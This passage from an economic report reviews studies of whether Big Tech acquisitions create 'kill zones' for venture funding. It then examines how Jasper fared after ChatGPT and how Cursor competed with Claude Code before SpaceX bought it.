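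Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, defined markets more narrowly. They matched 2,023 American startups acquired between 2014 and 2016, by any buyer, with similar startups that stayed independent. Like Kamepalli and colleagues, they used business descriptions to find other firms doing similar work. Average venture investment in the acquired startups' markets tripled relative to the comparison group, and the increase was greatest where few funded startups were already competing.

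Jin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference when the buyer was one of the five largest technology companies. But they note that those companies made only 1.42% of technology acquisitions between 2010 and 2020, so this result probably depends on few purchases. Jin worked for Amazon in 2019 and 2020, and Jin and Wagman have both consulted for companies the study covers.

*Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation* (Gugler, Szücs and Wohak, 2023) also supports the existence of a kill zone. It examined several hundred acquisitions by the same five companies that Bauer and Prado studied, and found a clear fall in venture investment relative to control groups. The effect weakened as the five companies' products became more alike and they competed more with one another.

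In *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, Koski, Kässi and Braesemann (2026) also measured how many new firms appeared. They used 744 product categories from the startup database Crunchbase and added IBM to the list of buyers. They identified the first year in which one of the six giants bought a company in each category, then compared these categories with others the giants had not entered, matching them by industry and recent growth in the number of firms.

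Relative to the comparison markets, the rate at which new firms entered fell by more than 20% over five years in both the United States and the European Union, and venture investment in the EU fell by 56%. In the United States, the affected markets began with more funding than the comparison markets, but in the sample of markets followed for the full period, they had less by the fifth year. Koski and colleagues judge that the two groups were on similar paths before the purchases, but in that US sample the funding lead was already shrinking between the third and second years before the purchases. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a kill zone from that of losing a likely buyer.

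| Study | Purchases | Comparison | Venture funding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamepalli and colleagues | Nine by Google and Facebook, each over $500 million | 178 other large software acquisitions | Share of software funding falls by over 40% in three years |
| Bauer and Prado | 392 by five companies | Segments with the same history of acquisitions | Rises worldwide, then fades within a few quarters |
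| Jin and colleagues | 2,023 American startups, any buyer | Markets around similar startups that stayed independent | Triples |
| Gugler and colleagues | Several hundred by five companies | Control groups | Falls, but less so over time |
| Koski and colleagues | The first in each market by any of six companies | Matched markets that the giants had not entered | Falls by 56% in the EU over five years |

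The studies' findings may conflict partly because they cover different lengths of time. A purchase could attract investors for a few months and discourage them later. Koski and colleagues' matched European estimates fit this pattern: funding jumps in the year of the first purchase and drops back the year after. But their American estimates show no such jump.

How broadly a study defines markets may also affect its results. If investors move from products very close to Google's to others in the same broad segment, a study of 173 segments could miss the loss that a study of 744 categories detects. But Jin and colleagues also used narrow markets and found an increase. Most of the deals in their sample were ordinary, though, and large purchases by dominant platforms may have a different effect. The evidence does not establish that acquisitions by large technology companies generally reduce venture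 funding.

### Copying and the choice of what to build

A startup that expects trouble from a dominant company can also avoid competing with it. *The "Kill Zone"* (Motta and Shelegia, 2025) models a startup that sells a complement to a monopoly platform. The startup chooses whether to develop a competing platform or another product that doesn't compete with the platform. The monopolist then decides whether to copy the startup's existing product.

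By copying a startup's product, a monopolist can stop the startup from becoming a rival, because the copy cuts the profits that would help pay for the new platform. Suppose the maker of a photo app needs $50 million to build a social network. It has $20 million from the app and can borrow $30 million. If the monopolist releases a free copy and the startup has only $5 million from the app, it can no longer raise the full $50 million.

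A startup that foresees this may build another complement instead. The monopolist then has a reason not to copy it, even if copying would be profitable in the short run, because a new complement makes the platform more valuable. Investment moves away from products that could challenge the monopolist, but the total may not fall, so a study that measured only total funding would miss the change.

The possibility of a buyout can instead encourage a startup to compete with the monopolist. In an earlier version by Shelegia and Motta (2021), the monopolist will pay to get rid of a competitor, so a startup with some bargaining power may build a rival platform in the hope of selling it. Fewer startups then avoid the kill zone, though some still do. The monopolist can also copy the startup to lower the buyout price.

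The 2021 version describes how Facebook was developing its own photo app while it discussed a takeover with Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told his counterpart at Instagram that their dealings would determine "how much we're partners vs. competitors". Another app, Houseparty, which its founders called "the internet's living room", turned down an offer from Facebook. Facebook soon announced that its Messenger app would become a "virtual living room", and Houseparty lost half its active users between 2017 and 2018. These cases show that a platform can use copying as a threat, but they cannot show how many startups changed their plans because of it.

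Most of the evidence on the direction of innovation concerns acquisitions. *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* (Affeldt and Kesler, 2021) found that developers whose apps competed with an acquired app innovated less on those apps and shifted effort elsewhere. A 2018 study by Wang, cited by Jin and colleagues, found that entrepreneurs tend to develop inventions close to the patents of likely buyers, especially where a few companies dominate the buyers' market. A 2022 study by Warg, which they also cite, found that startups' inventions became more independent of likely buyers when venture capital was more plentiful. According to Koski and colleagues, a 2024 study by Eisfeld found that the chance of a buyout brings more, but less varied, startups into software markets.

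### Which findings could apply to AI labs

AI labs enter their customers' markets mostly by launching products, whereas all five funding studies measure the effects of acquisitions. The increases in funding that some of the studies found are the results least likely to apply to AI labs. Investors learn from an acquisition that a market is promising and that somebody will pay for the companies in it. When a lab releases a contract-review tool, investors may learn that contract review is a good market, but no startup's shareholders have been paid. An expected launch could therefore discourage investors more than an expected acquisition would.

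Early users might put off adopting a startup's product if they expect an AI lab to launch a competing one, just as they would if they expected the lab to buy the startup. A law firm that expects its AI supplier to add contract review next year can hold off on installing a startup's version. The expected launch gives users a reason to wait only if installing the product is costly, as it is when the firm must train its staff and connect its document systems. Someone choosing a simple writing tool can use the startup's product now and switch later.

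Network effects make copying much more harmful to a startup. In Kamepalli and colleagues' theory, a newcomer loses all its users if an existing social network copies it perfectly, because people can have the same features without leaving their friends. A lawyer gains little from other lawyers using the same contract tool, so a startup whose product is as good as the lab's can still find customers if its price is competitive. The effect may also be weaker for firms that depend on a lab's model, judging by the nine purchases. Investment fell by 76% when Google or Facebook bought a potential substitute, such as Instagram, but by 34% when it bought a complement, such as the advertising company DoubleClick.

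Motta and Shelegia's model is closer to what the labs do, since the monopolist enters by releasing a copy of the startup's product. But the monopolist's strategic motive for copying applies only to startups that could threaten the lab's main product, such as a coding company that trains its own models. If a lab copies a contract-review startup that has no plans to train its own models, the lab is more likely to want the profits from contract review.

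The labs also compete with one another. If one lab pays to stop a startup from becoming a rival, the others benefit without sharing the cost, so each has less reason to pay. A startup that several labs want to buy can also use their competing offers to negotiate, which would give it more of the bargaining power that Kamepalli and colleagues assume the platform holds.

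## Jasper and other early AI startups after ChatGPT

ChatGPT took business from some of OpenAI's own customers. The best-documented case is Jasper, which sold marketers a writing tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. OpenAI did not buy Jasper, and its chief executive said OpenAI had not set out to compete with it.

### From GPT-3 to a $1.5 billion valuation

Jasper's founders previously ran Proof, which sold widgets meant to make websites look more trustworthy. According to Contrary Research, Proof stopped growing in October 2020, and the founders laid off half the team and began trying GPT-3. HubSpot's *Hay Bales, Head Starts, and Hard Calls* says that one webinar brought in $44,000 of advance orders for a product that did not yet exist.

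Jasper launched in January 2021 as Conversion.ai, a product that used templates to write Facebook and Google ads. It reached $42.5 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) for 2021, and the founders settled on the name Jasper in January 2022. On October 18, 2022, Jasper (2022) announced that it had raised $125 million at a $1.5 billion valuation from investors led by Insight Partners.

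Jasper's recurring revenue was $72 million by November, according to Asplund's *AI writing goes enterprise*. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its service, including OpenAI's fees, was 60%. Many early customers were non-native English-speaking freelancers who resold Jasper's text on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. In Sacra's *How has Jasper's core customer profile changed in the last few months?*, the chief executive, Dave Rogenmoser, said the customers were still mostly individuals and small businesses. Such customers typically paid monthly, so they could leave quickly.

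### Jasper's losses in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, six weeks after Jasper announced its funding round. The Information's *The Best Little Unicorn in Texas* reports that Rogenmoser found out from a post in a chat channel the two companies shared. The free chatbot worked much like Jasper's main product, so he arranged a call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and asked what else OpenAI was planning. By Rogenmoser's account, Altman said that ChatGPT would not stay free forever, that its popularity had surprised him, and that "we're not trying to go and compete with our partners."

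OpenAI kept a free version of ChatGPT and added a $20 monthly subscription. Asplund reports that customers left $50 plans at Jasper and its smaller competitor Copy.ai for the free or paid version of ChatGPT, and that revenue at these companies stalled or fell.

McKay reports in *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows* that in January 2023 Jasper projected recurring revenue of $140 million, apparently for the end of that year, although McKay writes 2022. By the summer, Jasper had cut its 2023 forecast by at least 30%. If the cut was from $140 million, the new forecast was at most $98 million, compared with the $80 million McKay reports for 2022. Jasper may therefore still have expected to grow, but far more slowly than it had told investors.

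On July 10, in *A difficult decision today to set Jasper up for the future*, Rogenmoser (2023) announced layoffs and a narrower focus on marketing teams at mid-size and large companies. *Jasper AI Laying Off Staff 9 Months After $125M Raise* puts the workforce at slightly more than 150 a few months earlier, but the number laid off is unknown. In September Jasper lowered the value of its shares from more than $4.20 to about $3.34, according to Ben's Bites. McKay estimates that this implied a company value of $1.2 billion. This internal valuation affects employees' equity, but no outside investor had paid that price. The same month, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Timothy Young, a former president of Dropbox, would replace Rogenmoser as chief executive to help win larger customers.

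### What ChatGPT replaced

Jasper's templates were useful with GPT-3, which often needed a carefully worded prompt to produce a usable advertisement. The customer picked a type of text and filled in some details, and Jasper supplied the rest of the prompt. ChatGPT could work from a plain request, so the templates lost much of their value. Turing Post's *Jasper AI* called the company a "thin wrapper" around OpenAI's model. The term compares a product with what the model can do alone, so a product can become a thinner wrapper when the model improves, even if its own code stays the same.

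In 2022 ChatGPT had no company accounts, could not apply a company's brand rules to everything its staff wrote, and did not connect to the systems marketers use to send emails and track customers. Jasper built its new business around these needs. Its software reads a company's brand guidelines and descriptions of its audiences, and applies them to each text. *Ushering in Jasper's next phase of hypergrowth, powered by apps and workflows* (Young, 2024) describes a campaign in which one Jasper manager used the software to combine customer records with material from target companies' websites, write 6,000 personalised emails for 2,000 accounts, and pass them to another system for sending.

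OpenAI soon also filled part of this gap. It released a version of ChatGPT for large companies in late August 2023, nine months after the original, and one for smaller teams in early 2024.

### Jasper and Copy.ai after the change of strategy

Young reported that by October 2024 Jasper had more than 850 enterprise customers and had doubled its revenue from them in a year. In May 2025 Jasper said it had more than 900 enterprise customers and that its enterprise recurring revenue had tripled over the past year. Neither announcement gives total revenue, which could have stayed flat if revenue from individuals fell by as much as enterprise revenue grew. Everything-PR projects about $180 million in revenue for 2026 but names no source.

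Jasper is still in business. On December 3, 2026, Jasper (2026) announced that the research firm Forrester had named it a leader in software for creating and optimising content. Jasper says that nearly 20% of the Fortune 500 use it, according to MarketScale's *Jasper names a CMO and CFO as enterprise AI marketing shifts*. Jasper now places engineers inside customers' marketing teams, according to Blake (2026) in *Jasper AI Platform Delivers 342% ROI Per Forrester*. Blake cautions that Jasper paid for the study behind the 342% return in the title, and that the study describes a composite customer instead of a real one.

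Jasper lost many of its first customers to the AI labs' products, but those products later gave it something new to sell. In June 2026 it launched a tool that monitors how a company's brand appears in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and starts work on improving the results. Companies want this because people now look for products through chatbots.

Copy.ai was much smaller, with $10 million in recurring revenue in November 2022. It also moved towards larger customers, with software that researches a potential buyer, writes a series of emails and enters them in the seller's customer database. Asplund says GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, made such products possible because it reasoned better than earlier models and could take in much more text at once. A better OpenAI model therefore helped both companies recover from competition with OpenAI, though Asplund gives no revenue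 figures to show that Copy.ai's new strategy worked.

### OpenAI's developer conference of November 2023

OpenAI held its first developer conference on November 6, 2023. E2B, a tooling company, wrote that there had been rumours for weeks that the announcements would kill many AI startups.

OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable model that accepted up to 128,000 tokens at a time, roughly the length of a 300-page book. *OpenAI DevDay* (Crouse, 2023) also describes custom GPTs, specialised versions of ChatGPT that any paying user could make by writing instructions and uploading files, without writing code. The Assistants API let developers build similar features into their own products.

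File handling was the most direct threat to small startups, some of which sold tools for asking questions about a PDF. These tools split a document into chunks and turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the tool finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's and sends them to the model with the question. OpenAI told developers that they would no longer need to build this themselves because the Assistants API would do it. Developers could also now send many documents to the model whole.

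The announcements helped other startups. A company that sold tax advice and needed document search as one part of its product could now get it from OpenAI and pay less for the model, though the same release could ruin a firm whose product was document search.

OpenAI also announced a store for custom GPTs. InfoQ (2023) reported concerns that OpenAI could watch which third-party ideas became popular and build them into its own platform, much as critics accused Amazon of doing with its sellers. Another concern was that developers would find it hard to move their work to another supplier.

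LangChain, whose software also handled chunking and document search, remains in business. Its software worked with models from different companies, while the Assistants API worked only with OpenAI's. OpenAI later replaced the Assistants API with a newer one and scheduled the old one to shut down on August 26, 2026, so developers who had chosen it over a startup's tool had to rebuild part of their software.

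### Altman's advice to founders

In April 2024 the investor Harry Stebbings interviewed Altman and Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, for the podcast 20VC. Stebbings said he was not investing in any AI application companies because OpenAI's releases had wiped out whole groups of them. According to the transcript, 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, Altman replied that founders can assume models will stay as they are and build small additions to make up for their faults, or assume models will keep improving at the same pace. He thought 95% should assume the models will keep improving, but that many startups had assumed they would not. He said "we're going to steamroll you" of companies whose products would become unnecessary once GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, because improving the model was OpenAI's basic job.

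Altman added that a "giant set of startups" would benefit from a better model. The newsletter summary of the advice in 20VC (2024) omits this, which makes his remark sound more like a threat to startups in general. Lightcap suggested that investors ask a company whether a hundredfold improvement in the model would excite it. OpenAI had an interest in giving an encouraging answer, since it sells its models to the companies that Stebbings was refusing to fund.

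Jasper's experience shows a weakness in Lightcap's test. A better model would have improved Jasper's text, so Jasper could reasonably have welcomed one in 2022. But the amount customers will pay for a product depends on how much better it is than their alternative, and a new model can improve both. The table gives invented figures for a freelancer and a company's marketing team, and assumes the alternative is free.

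| Invented customer ($ a month) | Value of Jasper | Value of the alternative | Most the customer would pay for Jasper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer, before ChatGPT | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Freelancer, after ChatGPT | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| Marketing team, before ChatGPT | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Marketing team, after ChatGPT | 1,500 | 400 | 1,100 |

The freelancer cancels a $50 subscription even though Jasper has become more useful to them. The marketing team would now pay more, because brand rules and connections to other systems make better text more valuable to it. Jasper's move towards larger customers fits this pattern. Altman's advice fits it too, provided that founders compare their product with what the lab will be able to offer.

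It is hard to predict which startups will keep their markets as AI labs improve their products. Altman described OpenAI's job as improving the model "and its tooling", so document-search startups could have been right about the next model and still lost their market to a new tool. He also expected the most successful AI in the long run to be the one that knows a user's whole life and connects to everything they use. An assistant with that much context could also learn a company's brand rules and work inside its marketing systems, which would narrow Jasper's lead with marketing teams. Coding startups face the same difficulty because each better model improves both Cursor and Anthropic's competing product, Claude Code.

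Rogenmoser had expected competition to hurt the labs first, predicting in Sacra's *How does the declining cost of computing power affect Jasper's AI strategy* that models would become interchangeable sooner than applications would. Cheaper and more plentiful models lower an application company's costs, but they also make its product easier to copy.

### Failures with other causes

Jasper had problems besides ChatGPT. Asplund points to a rush of similar writing tools and to new AI features in Notion, Grammarly, Microsoft Word and Google Docs, where many people already did their writing. Some of these products used OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could have helped take Jasper's customers even without releasing a chatbot. Jasper had also grown from nine employees to more than 200, by HubSpot's count, and its founders came to think they were better at starting companies than at running large ones.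 HubSpot's venture arm invested in Jasper, which may make HubSpot's account of the change of chief executive more flattering.

Luck may have helped Jasper survive as much as its brand controls did, since it had raised $125 million just before it needed to rebuild. Asplund expected the move to larger customers to go best at startups that were valued below $1 billion and still run by their founders. Jasper made the move even though it met neither condition after September 2023.

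Little is known about the many smaller firms that closed. By 2024 "OpenAI killed my startup" was a common enough joke that Altman mentioned it, but many young companies fail regardless of what their suppliers do. Proof, the Jasper founders' previous product, stalled in 2020, and no AI lab was involved. If it had stalled in early 2023, people might well have blamed ChatGPT. Measuring OpenAI's effect would require comparing startups exposed to its releases with similar ones that were not, as Leyden did for apps that competed with Apple's.

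## Cursor and Claude Code

Jasper lost customers to a general chatbot, but the code editor Cursor faced a more direct threat. Anthropic, one of its main suppliers, released a coding product for the same programmers. Cursor's revenue kept growing, but its market share fell and it paid much of what it earned to the labs in fees. On August 14, 2026, SpaceX, which owns an AI lab, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

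### How Cursor became a large buyer of Claude

Anysphere's four founders first tried to build AI tools for mechanical engineers. According to Contrary Research, they switched to programming by mid-2022 because they saw limits in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which worked as a plugin inside other editors. Anysphere built its own editor, Cursor, so that its AI could suggest changes anywhere on the screen. It released Cursor in March 2023, with early investment from OpenAI's startup fund (Garfinkle, 2026, *Cursor's crossroads*).

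Cursor handles quick jobs, such as finishing a line of code, with small models that Anysphere adapted itself. For harder requests it bought tokens from the labs. Asplund's *Claude Code vs. Cursor* calls Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the backbone of "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and a model writes it. Sales to Cursor and similar products helped Anthropic reach an estimated $1.4 billion in annual recurring revenue by March 2025.

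Those purchases also made Anthropic dependent on a few buyers. In August 2025 VentureBeat warned that much of Anthropic's revenue came from two customers. Ding argues in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that a lab in this position has good reason to sell directly to programmers. A reseller like Cursor controls the relationship with users, so it can switch them to a cheaper model as soon as another lab offers one.

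Claude Code's origins were less calculated than this suggests. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) describes it as a side project by Boris Cherny, an Anthropic employee. So many of the company's engineers started using it that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether Cherny was forcing them to. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic could have developed the tool for its own staff and later seen it as a way to reach Cursor's users.

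### From editor to agent

Anthropic released Claude Code as a "research preview" in February 2025. It began as a program for the terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. The programmer describes a task, and the model reads the relevant files, changes them, runs the code and tries to fix any errors. Software that works through a series of steps like this is called an agent.

Cursor suited people who wanted to read and edit the code as it appeared. It added agents in 2024, before Claude Code came out, but most people still thought of it as an editor. Use of Claude Code grew rapidly when Anthropic released its stronger Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 models in May 2025. By March 2026, Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, accepted that the editor was no longer the right form for the product, and said that 95% of Cursor's users used its agents.

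The table below follows both products. Revenue is annualised (recent sales projected over a full year) except where the table gives a quarterly figure. Some of Cursor's figures are estimates from Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack*, and the details of Cursor's largest funding round come from Towards AI. The later figures for Anthropic as a whole come from Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The market shares are percentages of spending on AI coding tools by users of Ramp's company cards, and Tech Jacks Solutions took them from a CNBC report.

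| Date | Cursor | Claude Code and Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Raises $60 million | – | Garfinkle |
| September 2024 | – | Anthropic's revenue about $800 million | Asplund |
| End of 2024 | Revenue about $100 million | – | Sacra |
| February 2025 | – | Claude Code released as a preview | Garfinkle |
| March 2025 | Revenue about $200 million | Anthropic's revenue about $1.4 billion | Sacra; Asplund |
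| May 2025 | Revenue $500 million | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 released | Garfinkle |
| June 2025 | 41% of coding spending on Ramp cards | – | Tech Jacks Solutions |
| October 2025 | Revenue $1 billion | – | Garfinkle |
| November 2025 | Raises $2.3 billion | – | Towards AI |
| Early 2026 | Revenue above $2 billion | Claude Code's revenue $2.5 billion, with over 300,000 business customers | Garfinkle |
| March 2026 | 67% of the Fortune 500 use Cursor | – | Garfinkle |
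| May 2026 | Revenue about $4 billion; 26% of coding spending on Ramp cards | Claude Code has about 50% of the same spending; Anthropic's revenue $47 billion | Sacra; Tech Jacks Solutions; Patience |
| July to September 2026 | SpaceX completes its purchase | Anthropic's revenue $16.8 billion for the quarter | Advisor Perspectives; Mowshowitz |

The customer count for Claude Code may be too high, because in September 2025 Anthropic gave the same figure as its total number of business customers.

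Cursor's share of Ramp spending fell by more than a third in a year when its revenue grew about eightfold. The market was growing so fast that Cursor could lose market share to Claude Code and still gain customers. Many people also used both. All six developers and founders Garfinkle interviewed combined several coding tools.

Data from email receipts are consistent with this. YipitData compared 324 Americans who had cancelled Cursor between July 2025 and January 2026 with 1,125 paying users who had not. From spring 2025 to spring 2026, the share with a Claude subscription rose by 34.9 percentage points among those who cancelled, but also by 23.6 points among those who stayed. The receipts can't show why anyone cancelled, and Claude subscriptions also cover uses other than coding.

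### Flat subscriptions and API prices

Programmers who use agents heavily can consume far more tokens than a cheap subscription would cover. When Claude Code users still paid by the token, they spent an average of $6 a day, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code*. Over 20 working days that comes to $120, while Cursor's main plan for individuals cost $20 a month. Anthropic then included Claude Code in its flat subscriptions, which InterCapital lists at $20 a month for Claude Pro and $100 to $200 for Claude Max.

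A lab can afford such a plan more easily than its customer can. In this invented example, an editor company and a lab each have three subscribers who pay $200 a month. At each company, one subscriber uses tokens that would cost $1,000 at API prices, and the other two use $100 worth each. Running the model costs the lab 40% of the API price.

| Invented example ($ a month, three subscribers) | Editor company buying through the API | Lab running its own model |
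|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | 600 | 600 |
| Cost of tokens | 1,200 | 480 |
| Profit or loss | −600 | +120 |

The lab loses $200 on the heavy user but makes $160 on each of the others. The editor company would need to charge an average of $400 to break even. If it charged everyone that much, the light users would leave, because they could buy the same tokens directly for $100, and the company would keep only its most expensive customer.

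The lab's advantage shrinks when its computers are running at full capacity. Every token it gives a subscriber is then one it can't sell through the API, so the heavy user costs it up to $1,000 in lost sales instead of $400.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it loses on heavy users. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* summarises a Forbes report on an internal Cursor analysis, which estimated that a $200 monthly plan could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025. A person who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending patterns put the figure at about $5,000 in 2026. Both figures are maximums for the heaviest users, and the first comes from a competitor. If the estimates are based on API prices, Anthropic's actual cost is lower.

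Cursor also sold some subscriptions at a loss. One of its backers told Garfinkle that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business." The newsletter Newcomer reported that Cursor's gross margin was negative overall, mainly because some individual developers ran up huge Anthropic bills that Cursor had to pay. Companies were better customers because they paid partly by usage.

### The price change of June 2025

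Until June 16, 2025, Cursor's $20 Pro plan included 500 fast requests a month to the labs' models. FinTech Weekly's *Cursor Faces Backlash Over Pro Plan Pricing Shift* notes that subscribers who used them up still got unlimited slower responses. A request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two, so the allowance covered 250 such requests.

Charging by the number of requests stopped making sense once agents could spend a long time on a single request. The hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones, according to Cursor's *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025). The new plan included $20 of usage at the labs' API prices and charged for anything beyond that at cost. Only Auto mode remained unlimited, because it let Cursor choose the model. Cursor also introduced Ultra, a $200 plan with 20 times as much usage.

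At the median, $20 paid for about 225 requests to Sonnet 4, or roughly 9 cents each. A subscriber who used all 250 Sonnet requests under the old plan would therefore have cost Cursor about $22 in API fees, $2 more than the subscription brought in. If every request had cost ten times the median, the bill would have been about $220. The same $20 covered about 550 requests to Google's Gemini or 650 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

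Many subscribers thought "unlimited" still applied to every model, and some received unexpected charges. Willison wrote in the blog post *Cursor* that the change had "confused a lot of people." On July 4 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised and offered refunds.

Kilo, an independent company with an open-source coding tool, pointed out that Cursor now priced its product the same way as Kilo, which passes on the cost of tokens without a mark-up. Kilo's *Cursor’s 500 requests => “unlimited” => 225 requests* describes the change as a cut of more than half, but Sonnet requests had counted double, so the typical user's fast allowance for that model fell by only a tenth, from 250 to 225. Losing unlimited slower responses probably mattered more to many people.

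Kilo's customers pay for the tokens they use, so heavy users don't cause it losses. But Kilo earns nothing on those tokens and has to make its money elsewhere. It also can't match a subsidised Claude subscription any better than Cursor could, because its customers pay the full API price for Claude.

Cursor raised prices again in July 2026. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some companies moved to Claude Code while others chose open-source tools, which cut some coding bills by up to 97%. Claude Code was also becoming more expensive, according to Semafor, so the low prices that hurt Cursor may have been temporary.

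### Cursor's defences

Cursor had always offered models from several labs, which protected it if one supplier raised its prices or restricted access. Anthropic had restricted access for Windsurf, a rival editor, in June 2025. Auto mode added to this protection by letting Cursor send work to whichever model had spare capacity. But OpenAI had its own coding agent, Codex, and Google sold coding tools too, so when Cursor bought less from Anthropic, the money often went to another competitor.

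Cursor could reduce that dependence by training its own models. It released the first version of Composer, a model for coding agents, in 2025. Sacra says Cursor describes it as four times faster than models of similar intelligence. Version 1.5 used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. For Composer 2, Cursor also continued pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text and code.

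Cursor built Composer 2 by training Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 further on coding. Towards AI reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, and 73.7 on a version of the public test SWE-bench. Garfinkle writes that Composer beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on some tests, and that Composer 2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but was cheap to run. These results suggest that a company can get close to the best models, at least in coding, without paying for all of the training itself.

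Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. According to Amplifying, it also started from a Moonshot model, but Cursor says that more than 85% of Composer 2.5 is its own work. That percentage doesn't measure how well Composer would perform without Moonshot's contribution. Moonshot can't take back a model Cursor has already downloaded, but Cursor has no guarantee that Moonshot will release its next one.

Cursor's third advantage was data from its editor. The editor can record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, rewrites it or deletes it an hour later, and Cursor can use these records to train a model to write code that people keep. Semafor expected this data to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. No published test isolates the data's effect, though, and Claude Code gives Anthropic a growing supply of similar data.

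Training models is expensive because it requires vast amounts of computing and people whom few companies can attract. Cursor lost two senior engineers, Jason Ginsberg and Andrew Milich, to Elon Musk's AI lab xAI. In April 2026, Cursor turned to xAI, by then part of SpaceX, for the computing it needed to train larger versions of Composer.

### The sale to SpaceX

On April 21, 2026, SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If it didn't buy Cursor, it would pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work (WTOP, 2026). Even the smaller sum was about three times the $3.38 billion Cursor had raised in total from investors, according to Sacra's *Cursor*.

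In March, Cursor was reportedly raising funds at a valuation of $50 billion, but Contrary Research's *Cursor's $60 Billion Escape Hatch* says late-stage investors showed little interest. It also says the fees Cursor paid to Anthropic and OpenAI had greatly reduced its margins.

SpaceX decided in June to go ahead with the purchase, just after listing its shares at $135 each. Its AI business, now called SpaceXAI, had few business customers, and its Grok models had lagged behind competitors at coding. Cursor offered SpaceX a large base of professional programmers. In return, Cursor would gain access to SpaceX's GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* quotes Cursor as calling them "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world".

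Cursor presented Grok 4.6, released two days before the sale closed, as an early example of what the companies could build together. By November the "Models" menu on Cursor's front page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok models. OpenAI had by then announced that it would withdraw its models from the editor. According to Simplify, Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic.

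### What investors earned

Anysphere's first outside investor on record is Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The AI Corner's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor* (2026) says Alameda paid $200,000 for about 5% of the company in April 2022. A year later, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake for the same amount. At SpaceX's price, 5% of the company would be worth $3 billion.

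The last column of this table estimates what each dollar invested was worth in the sale. The estimate accounts for shares Anysphere sold in later rounds, which reduced earlier investors' stakes, but not for shares it gave to employees. Anysphere announced the last two valuations, and the two before them come from press reports.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Value of $1 in the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
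| April 2022 | $200,000 from Alameda | About $4 million | – |
| Mid-2024 | $60 million | $400 million | About $120 |
| Around January 2025 | $105 million | $2.5 billion | About $20 |
| June 2025 | $900 million | $9.9 billion | About $5.60 |
| November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion | About $2 |

Even the November investors, who bought in when Claude Code was already a serious competitor, doubled their money on paper in nine months. SpaceX paid in shares instead of cash. MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026) puts the number at about 389.29 million, or roughly $154 a share. At the June listing price of $135, they would be worth about $52.6 billion, so the final return depends on when investors can sell and at what price.

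### Whether the case supports the fear

Cursor is a counterexample to investors' worry that a lab will make a coding startup worthless. It sold for a large sum and at a high multiple of revenue, close to what investors had paid in November, before its troubles became widely known. Those investors paid about 29 times annualised revenue. SpaceX agreed on its price in April, when revenue was above $2 billion, so it paid at most 30 times.

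But the price depended on an unusual buyer. SpaceX had a lab and huge amounts of computing power but no successful coding product, and it could pay with its own shares. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Cursor in early 2025. Competition among the labs created Cursor's problem, but it also made Cursor valuable to a lab that had fallen behind. A smaller coding company with the same costs and fewer users could not count on such an offer.

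The case better supports the fear that a startup can't stay independent when its supplier competes with it. In March 2026 Truell told Garfinkle that he wanted to build a "long-lasting, independent, generational company", and a month later SpaceX had the right to buy it. Claude Code was probably not the only reason for the deal. Cursor wanted to train large models, and the cost might have pushed it towards a company with its own data centres anyway. But the labs' fees and Anthropic's subscriptions were much of the reason it wanted to train them.

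Anthropic seems to have gained from competing with Cursor, its customer. In early 2026 Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, while Cursor collected roughly $2 billion from all its users, only part of which went to Anthropic. Cursor was still one of Anthropic's biggest customers when SpaceX bought it, so C, the API profit that a lab loses in the market it enters, was probably small at first. C may grow now that Cursor's owner has its own model to promote. Whether Claude Code has made up for the lost API business in profit as well as revenue depends on how much Anthropic spends on its heaviest subscribers, which it has not disclosed.

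## Anthropic's products for lawyers and designers

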